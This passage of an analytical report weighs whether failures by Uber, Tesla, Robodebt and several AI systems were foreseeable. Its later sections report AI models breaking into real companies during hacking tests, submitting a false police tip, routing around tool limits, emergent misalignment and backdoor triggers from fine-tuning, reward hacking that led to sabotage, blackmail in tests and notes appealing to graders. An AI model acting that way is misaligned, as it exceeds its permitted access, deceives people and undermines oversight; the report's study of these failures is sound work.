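Five days later, on a Sunday night, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. Hard braking could have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds.

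But the software kept changing Herzberg's classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the software couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It didn't detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even then it didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to wait one second in an emergency in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

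In the passages that news outlets quoted, Miller blamed the technology in general and described none of these software faults. He was much more accurate about supervision. The operator had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. A camera filmed her throughout, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Her supervisor told investigators he had never watched one of her, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and avoid the crash.

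The NTSB also agreed with Miller about the missing second operator. Uber had moved to one operator per car in autumn 2017, after installing a tablet for recording problems. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made this work easier, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it and had nobody alongside to spot a danger or notice if they were using a phone.

Miller had urged the unit to build "a culture rooted in safety". The NTSB found that it had no safety division or safety plan, and that its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

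Other parts of the email fit the evidence less well. Miller wrote that several operators lacked proper training, but the operator in the crash had completed a three-week course, driven the route 73 times and earned a bonus. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Miller also complained that Uber rarely fired operators who repeatedly broke the rules (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018 and dismissed nine of them.

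Miller's email and Uber's records differ most on accidents. The email said a car was damaged nearly every other day, usually because of the operator or the technology. That rate would mean about 14 damaged cars in February alone. Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting scrapes, such as hitting a kerb, or accidents while a person was driving. But an executive who compared the email with the crash records might have decided that Miller was exaggerating.

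The email would still score about 8 out of 10. It gets 2 points each for system, setting and remedy, because Miller wrote about these test cars on public roads and asked for a second operator. It gets 1 for mechanism, because he identified the weak supervision but not the software faults, and 1 for consequence, because he described accidents and damaged cars but not a pedestrian's death. When the email leaked, Miller was working for a company led by an engineer Uber had fired, which might be a reason to doubt his later comments. But he wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight can't have shaped it.

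The failure counts as foreseen but not acted on. According to The Verge, the only direct reply Miller received was an assurance from his own manager that somebody would look into the issues. Uber therefore either did not accept the warning or accepted it without acting on it. Uber says its internal safety review covered the email's concerns, but that review came after Herzberg's death.

### Was five days enough?

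Uber couldn't have repaired the software in five days. It took nine months to return to the road, and by then its cars could predict jaywalking and would brake in an emergency even if braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber expected a full safety management system to take four or five years.

Grounding the cars would have been much quicker, and Uber did it at all its test sites immediately after the crash. Miller's other proposals also needed little preparation. Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe. An 85 per cent cut would have left six cars, which need only twelve operators at a time. Uber would have driven fewer miles, and former employees told Wired that leaders were then telling staff to "crush miles". Miller argued that the cars already collected more data than the unit needed.

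Still, a careful executive might have wanted a few days to check such an alarming email, especially if its accident figures didn't match the company's records. The company could have grounded the fleet within five days, but the short time makes it harder to condemn people for not doing so.

The case against Uber is stronger if we start in autumn 2017, when the company removed the second operator despite some employees' concerns (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, told Wired that his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change. Both accounts appeared after the crash, and Uber says cost was not a factor in the decision. But the phone violations were recorded before the crash, and they show that some operators were not watching the road. Uber therefore had about five months to restore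 the second operator or check the recordings more often.

An Uber employee who wanted to warn someone outside the company would have had few options. Arizona set up an oversight committee for self-driving cars in 2015, but it met only twice, and the state collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

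After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on during self-driving. Uber had disabled it because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its standard braking would have avoided hitting her in 17. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real figure might have been lower.

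### Tesla: the recommendations of 2017

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing the road. Brown was using Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead but requires the driver to watch the road the whole time. Tesla designed the steering feature for motorways, where no traffic crosses, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where Brown died.

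In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems weren't designed for, and to find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention. It also asked the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to check that carmakers had installed the first of these safeguards. An NTSB document carried by autoevolution gives the wording of the requests.

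Tesla replied publicly that it would evaluate the recommendations and promised to remain "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot was not a self-driving system and that drivers had to stay attentive (Fortune, 2017). After Brown's death, it had already shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. The NTSB did not consider hands on the wheel a good measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

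Most of the carmakers told the NTSB how they planned to keep drivers engaged. In October 2021, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not responded to the recommendations after four years. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that Homendy also criticised the company for releasing its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software in the meantime.

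By then more people had died, including a driver in Mountain View, California, whose Tesla steered into a motorway barrier while on Autopilot in March 2018. He had a game running on his phone. Autopilot was made for this type of road, so only the recommendation about driver attention could have helped.

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was almost a repeat of Brown's. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a road that wasn't a motorway, and the Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner, died. As a warning of this crash, the 2017 recommendation would score 9 or 10. It followed an investigation of the same kind of death and described the same system on the same kind of road, and a limit on where Autopilot worked would have kept Autopilot off there. A strict judge might take a point off for system because Banner's car was a newer model.

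### Tesla's case

Tesla's main defence is that it told drivers to stay attentive. The owner's manual and the car's screen both gave this instruction, and a driver who ignored the warnings for long enough lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Tesla also disputed limiting a driver-assistance system to certain roads. It told the NTSB that such limits didn't apply to Autopilot, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use.

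This argument has some force. Drivers can turn on ordinary cruise control on a winding road, and most people would blame the driver if a crash resulted. Brown's car had repeatedly warned him to put his hands back on the wheel. In 2023 two California juries sided with Tesla in lawsuits over crashes, one of them fatal, that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

Telling people to pay attention works badly when a machine does nearly all the driving. The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems in aircraft, control rooms and ships, and concluded that humans are "very poor at this task". The more reliable the system, the less closely people tend to watch it. Google had seen this in 2013, when it let employees commute in its self-driving cars. It told them to watch the road, but Wired reports that some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept. Google ended the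 trial within weeks.

A carmaker that knows this can foresee that some drivers will ignore its instructions. The instructions may justify holding those drivers partly responsible, but they are a weak reason to omit a safeguard that would protect other people on the road.

The recommendations stopped at different steps. Tesla disputed the recommended limit on roads, so that warning stopped at the third step, acceptance. Tesla accepted that inattention was a problem and made its alerts stricter, but people kept dying, so the fix didn't work well enough.

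### The recall and the Benavides verdict

The NTSB has no regulatory authority, as PBS notes, and can only make recommendations to companies and other agencies, while NHTSA can require a recall. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and "the foreseeability of driver misuse" created an unreasonable risk, a request that NHTSA (2020) reproduces in its reply. NHTSA opened a formal investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles.

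In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. NHTSA had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall, which was a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It still let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for, so Tesla adopted only part of what the NTSB had asked for six years earlier.

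NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed.

The crash that cost Tesla the most happened in April 2019 near Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

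Tesla said the verdict was wrong. It pointed out that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. A limit on where Autopilot worked would have kept it off on that road. This might not have saved Benavides, because the driver might have reached for the phone anyway. But he testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles, so he was less likely to have reached for it without Autopilot.

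In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. California's motor vehicle department had ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, which weakened Tesla's claim that it told drivers clearly what the system could do. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing early in 2026. It still sells the more capable Full Self-Driving system, which also requires the driver to watch the road.

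### Safety recommendations without legal force

There are good reasons to let the NTSB demand a company's records without letting it force the company to fix the problems they reveal. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to lose by cooperating. Uber's head of system safety was a member of the group that examined the company's operations, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Because the NTSB doesn't write the rules, it can also criticise the agency that does, as it did when it listed NHTSA's inaction among the causes of the Delray Beach crash.

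Companies can ignore the NTSB's recommendations, and the two American cases suggest when they are likely to. Uber made most of its changes before the recommendations were published, but it had strong reasons to. Arizona had suspended its permission to test, Pennsylvania had to authorise its return to the road, and the crash was national news. Its self-driving unit was still developing its cars, so it had no customers who would miss a feature. Tesla needed nobody's permission to keep selling Autopilot, and limiting the roads where it worked would have taken away something customers had paid for.

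By law, the US Department of Transportation must reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. After the Uber crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA, which is part of the department, to make companies submit safety assessments before they test self-driving cars on public roads. The NTSB sent the letter on 11 December 2019 (NTSB, 2019), and NHTSA answered 86 days later, on 6 March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). A written reply puts the agency's reasons on record, where others can challenge them, though it doesn't guarantee action. Tesla, as a company, had no similar duty to explain why it rejected a limit on the roads where Autopilot could be used.

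### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. A computer compared two government records, divided one number by another and sent out letters. The case is still useful for studying AI failures because a royal commission traced the warnings about it through two government departments, the cabinet, an ombudsman and a tribunal.

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with tax office records of what employers had paid them over a year. If the tax office figure was higher, the government told them to explain the difference, sometimes for years long past. If they didn't reply, or no longer had their payslips, the system assumed they had earned the yearly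 income in 26 equal fortnightly amounts.

An example with invented rates shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full $500 in each.

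- Her income for the year is 13 × $1,600 = $20,800.
- The average is $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 a fortnight.
- At $800 a fortnight, her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150.
- The system concludes that she received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and demands $4,550.

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income isn't steady. Officials sometimes used averages before 2015, usually after someone had reviewed the case and tried to get better evidence. Robodebt removed most of that checking and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

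The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, and collected about A$751 million of it. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

### The legal advice of 2014

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed the Robodebt scheme in 2014. It asked for advice from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law. In December 2014 lawyers there advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law, because it based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight.

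In February 2015 a briefing warned Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the proposal would need a change in the law. But the version that went to the cabinet a few weeks later said no new legislation was needed and didn't explain that the scheme relied on averaging. In July 2023 the royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the need for legislation had disappeared when the proposal was essentially the same. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects the findings against him and says he relied on his department's advice that the scheme was lawful.

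Officials accepted the legal advice at least long enough to put it in the briefing, but then didn't act on it. Nobody passed it on to the rest of the cabinet, so for them it stopped at the second step.

As a prediction, the advice scores 2 points each for mechanism, system, setting and consequence. A fair score for remedy is 1, for a total of 9. The lawyers' advice implied that the government should either abandon averaging or change the law. Abandoning averaging would have prevented the harm, but changing the law might only have made the false debts legal, and the woman in the example would still have received a demand for $4,550.

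### From the tribunal to the courts

By January 2017 the press was running many stories about people with false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, began an investigation. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman both the 2014 advice and new advice it had obtained from one of the same lawyers, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the letters and poor service but did not say that the debts were unlawful. The royal commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman.

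People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average was not enough to prove a debt. The government had to show what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, even if the person hadn't sent in payslips. Carney made several such rulings that year.

The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions and might have settled the question for everyone. It corrected the individual debts and kept using averaging for other people. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level, so somebody with an identical debt had no easy way to learn that it was unlawful. The commission criticised the government for having no proper system for noticing when tribunal rulings cast doubt on a whole scheme.

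Tribunal members disagreed about averaging, and some upheld debts based on it. That could be a defence of the officials, since a department doesn't have to change its policy every time it loses a case, but it was also a good reason to get a clear ruling. In August 2018 the Department of Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, which advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the advice but never asked the firm to finalise it.

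The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government then sought the opinion of its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averages alone could not support a debt. The government stopped raising debts that way on 19 November, and eight days later it conceded the case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a debt she didn't owe.

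The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations, like the NTSB's, are not legally binding, but the government that received them had set up the inquiry after defeating Morrison's party in an election, and it accepted nearly all of them.

### Who had to answer

| Case | Who warned | Who could have acted | What obliged them to answer |
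|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | An operations manager | Uber's executives; Arizona could have set conditions for testing | Nothing obliged the executives to answer an employee's email |
| Tesla | A federal investigator, in public | Tesla; NHTSA could have sought a recall earlier | Nothing obliged Tesla; NHTSA had to reply in writing |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then tribunal members | Ministers and the heads of two departments | A duty to obey the law, and tribunal rulings that bound the government one case at a time |

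The Australian government had the strongest obligations of the three, yet it kept using income averaging for almost five years after its lawyers first warned against it. That advice and most of the tribunal rulings were confidential, so few outsiders could see that there were legal grounds to challenge the practice. The NTSB's recommendations to Tesla were public, but six years still passed before the recall.

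We can't tell from three cases which kinds of duty work best, but it is clearer what ended each delay. Uber stopped its tests after a death, Tesla changed its software when the regulator pressed for a recall, and the Australian government stopped averaging people's income nine months after the first of the two court cases began. For years the government had been able to settle each complaint separately, but in the Federal Court it would have had to defend the method itself in public.

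## Telling failures nobody could foresee from failures that were missed

Before the Uber, Tesla and Australian government failures, somebody described the danger. When nobody gave a warning, we still need to know whether the failure was missed or unforeseeable. We can list what people knew on the release date, name a check that would have revealed the fault, and estimate how much time and money the check would have taken.

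We make the list first because it limits which checks we may name. After a chatbot has told someone to put glue on a pizza, anyone can propose a test for that. A check counts only if something on the list gave the team a reason to run it.

Hindsight also makes checking look easier than it was, because we see only the check that would have worked. If the list suggested 40 equally plausible faults and each took two days to check, the fair estimate is 80 days of work. The cost of a check also has to be reasonable for the harm at stake. Suppose a check costs $2,000, would catch the fault four times in five, and the team thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the fault exists. On average the team would spend $2,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02) = $125,000 for each fault it caught, which is very little if the fault would cause a death but a lot if it would only cause a spelling mistake.

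### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later, after users had got it to praise Hitler and insult women and minorities. Tay copied some of the worst posts from users, because it would often repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", but it composed others itself.

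Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. He wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse. He admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but didn't say what Microsoft had overlooked.

Microsoft had some reason to be confident about Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes XiaoIce, a similar bot that Microsoft released in China in 2014 and that millions of people chatted with, often for comfort. But Chinese platforms remove political abuse and users can be punished for it, so XiaoIce's good record was weak evidence of how Americans on Twitter would treat Tay.

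A much closer precedent came thirteen months earlier, in February 2015, when Coca-Cola invited people to reply to unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. Its account automatically turned the text of those tweets into a cheerful picture made of letters. The news site Gawker wrote a bot that fed the campaign lines from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account posted them until the company stopped the campaign.

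Anyone who knew that story had a reason to ask ten people to spend a day trying to make Tay say something shameful. Ten testers can't try everything that thousands of hostile users will, but "repeat after me" is a simple trick they could have thought of. A company of Microsoft's size could easily have spared ten working days, so Tay's failure was foreseeable but missed.

### Gemini's pictures of the past

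Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew the feature three weeks later. When users asked for a German soldier of 1943, Gemini had drawn Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It had also produced historically inaccurate pictures of popes and American founding fathers.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in March that the main cause was a lack of thorough testing.

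Google was trying to correct a real fault of earlier image generators, which mostly drew white men when asked for a chief executive. A team worried about that would test whether the pictures varied enough, and Gemini would have passed easily.

The obvious question about a rule to "vary the people" in pictures is when it shouldn't apply. A tester could have written 200 requests that each named a time and place, asked for four pictures per request, and checked all 800 in a little over two hours at ten seconds each. The fault was so common that far fewer pictures would have revealed it.

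The closest thing to an earlier warning came from OpenAI's products. In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator, DALL-E 2, to show more varied people, and users soon worked out that it was adding words such as "black" and "female" to their requests. In October 2023 users extracted instructions from ChatGPT that required it to vary people's descent, but not to alter memes or the origins of fictional characters. So a competitor had apparently noticed that such a rule needs exceptions, though it didn't publicly warn about this.

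### Tests that reached the real internet

In 2026 Anthropic discovered four cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database of customers' data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

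Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists measures that could have revealed it, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Testing a route can be as simple as trying to open an outside web page from the test machine. Even at half a day for each test environment, that is little work compared with runs in which Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

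The later search also gives an idea of how much work a routine review would have taken. Anthropic started it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, and by the following day had found three of the cases among 141,006 runs. A routine review would have been slower, because these investigators knew what they were looking for. They also worked too quickly and missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January.

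Anthropic had enough money and staff for security. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. The company concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside firms, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

So far this is a clear case of a missed fault, but it becomes less clear if the fault lies in the model. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and Tim Hua disputed that explanation at the time. By September Anthropic thought instead that Claude had read the evidence in a biased way to keep believing that the internet was simulated, and had pursued its task recklessly.

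To find that fault beforehand, Anthropic would have needed a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its bounds. It had never run one, and its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99 per cent chance of showing the problem. The exercise was easy to run, but somebody had to think of it first, perhaps after a broken test had already shown what a model does when its task is impossible.

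Meta announced a similar accident on 6 August. During a test by Irregular, one of its models had got onto the internet and exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" (Ortutay 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during an Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name (The Next Web, *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*). Since three customers were affected, the error looks like a weakness in how one supplier set up its tests and how its customers checked them.

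In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, calls the incidents "preventable security mistakes". Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that the laboratories' accidents had different causes but that nobody had been monitoring any of them properly. Both were speaking after the incidents, but it takes little hindsight to think of checking whether an environment meant to be sealed off actually is.

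### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The police system marked the tip as spam and no officer read it.

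According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details or buying anything, and told it not to "submit anything destructive". These instructions did not clearly rule out submitting an ordinary form.

The company's explanation is that Claude seems to have been producing example content for the task. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", meaning working around a restriction when Claude should stop. Persistence fits other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), such as one where Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. It doesn't fit the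 tip well because Claude had no obstacle to work around, and a gap in the instructions is a better explanation.

Everybody who designs such a test knows that public web pages have forms and that real people read what is submitted through them. A tester could have opened 100 of the random pages in about a day, at five minutes each. The sample would probably not have included a murder case, but it would have included plenty of contact forms, which were enough to reveal the problem. Anthropic could also have blocked Claude from sending anything, though this would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

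Anthropic's own logs also contained a sign. Its agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August, according to reports that Novaknown cites. Nobody seems to have noticed the one in May. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, while reviewing old transcripts, and told the police nine days later.

### Whether an earlier warning changes the group

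Some of these failures look as though everyone missed them until a search turns up an earlier warning. The strongest warning we found concerns the Philadelphia tip. AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on the live internet. In November 2025 its organisers reported that Claude agents, including Haiku 4.5, had written about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most contained errors or made-up information. On Christmas Day another agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you message. Willison (2025) responded in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* that letting language models send email this way was irresponsible, and that a person should make every decision to contact a stranger.

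| Failure | Nearest earlier sign | Mechanism | System | Setting | Consequence | Remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Gawker's trick on Coca-Cola, 2015 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini's images | Exceptions in ChatGPT's instructions, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic's testing accidents | Reckless acts in its system cards, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Philadelphia tip | Willison on AI Village, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

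Willison's post names a general kind of system, a way it fails and a remedy that would have stopped the tip. A strict judge could take one point off for system, because the agents worked under a different set-up, and one for remedy, because the tip went through a police form rather than email, but the score would still be 5. The tip therefore counts as foreseen but not acted on, although it is unknown whether anyone at Anthropic had read the post. A competent team probably would have, since it was about the company's own models.

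Gawker's trick also scores 7, but Gawker wrote about one Coca-Cola campaign and didn't claim that other companies' bots would fail. By a strict definition, it gave no warning about Tay. A judge who reads the trick as a lesson for every account that repeats strangers' words would move Tay to the "foreseen" group. The sorter should record both readings.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had used low-level computer access to search for users' credentials. But that model was still in training in February 2026, so its card can't have been a warning about the January accident. For the later accidents, a score of 4 is just below the cut-off.

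If Meta's test ran after 30 July, when Anthropic named Irregular and described the open connection, Meta had a nearly perfect warning, worth 9 points. If the test ran earlier, Meta missed the fault in the same way as Anthropic. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but they hadn't told anybody outside the company.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known candidate for a result that nobody could have foreseen is a laboratory finding reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. All the examples were about programming.

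The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone should try when bored. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. It proposed that AI should enslave humans, admired Nazis, and recommended dangerous doses of medicine. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, so extra training on code was not enough to cause the harm. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for that code openly, for instance to teach a class on security. It also stayed normal. The harm seems to have come from what the original examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving people who trusted it.

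The team found the effect by accident while following up earlier work on whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing, they asked researchers to judge how surprising each result would be in a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. According to Owain Evans, who led the group, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. This survey is close to the safeguard of giving judges several outcomes without revealing which one occurred, and it is much better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had seen the result coming.

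*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had shown that a little extra training can undo a model's refusals. But the models in that paper became more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas Betley's gave malicious answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful. The 2023 paper would score about 4 as a warning.

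The check was surprisingly cheap. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) to train GPT-4o. If each example had about 300 tokens, the training cost around $45, and asking the model the questions cost less. Hundreds of research groups could have run the check, but they had no reason to.

Nobody could have foreseen that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Hitler, but a company that sold a coding assistant trained this way in 2024 would have missed a fault it could have caught. Testing the model on the company's usual range of conversations after the extra training would have revealed the fault quickly, because a fifth of the answers to some questions went wrong.

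One of the team's variants would have been harder to detect. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The model behaved normally unless the marker was present, so a tester who didn't know the marker could have asked thousands of questions without seeing any bad behavior. If somebody had slipped such examples into a company's training data in 2024, the resulting failure could fairly be called unforeseeable.

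Nobody was harmed in these experiments, so they are not failures as defined here and can't be examples of unforeseeable ones. But they changed what later teams could be expected to know. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in much smaller models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on real coding exercises also began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools.

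By August 2026 Anthropic was deliberately causing this kind of failure by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. A developer whose product failed this way now could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

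### Odd traits in released models

A few developers have publicly explained strange habits in their released models. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced this habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality.

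Probably nobody would have listed goblins as a risk. But a developer can find such a change without predicting it, by counting how often each word appears in answers from the old and new versions and looking at the largest differences. This takes an afternoon and some patience, because thousands of other words also change in frequency for unimportant reasons. The goblins were harmless, so more effort might not have been worthwhile.

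Anthropic caught one such trait early. In February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where no one had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to appeal to whoever graded it, and rolled the training back three days. As far as we know, no one had predicted the notes, but staff reading the model's output could see that something was wrong.

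When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. This behavior looked bizarre to many people. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now thinks the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Researcher Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) had suggested this mechanism two months before the release.

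*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a better candidate. In August 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse for several weeks. One cause was a misconfigured server, which made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. An automatic search for stray characters would have found the fault, and Anthropic has since added one.

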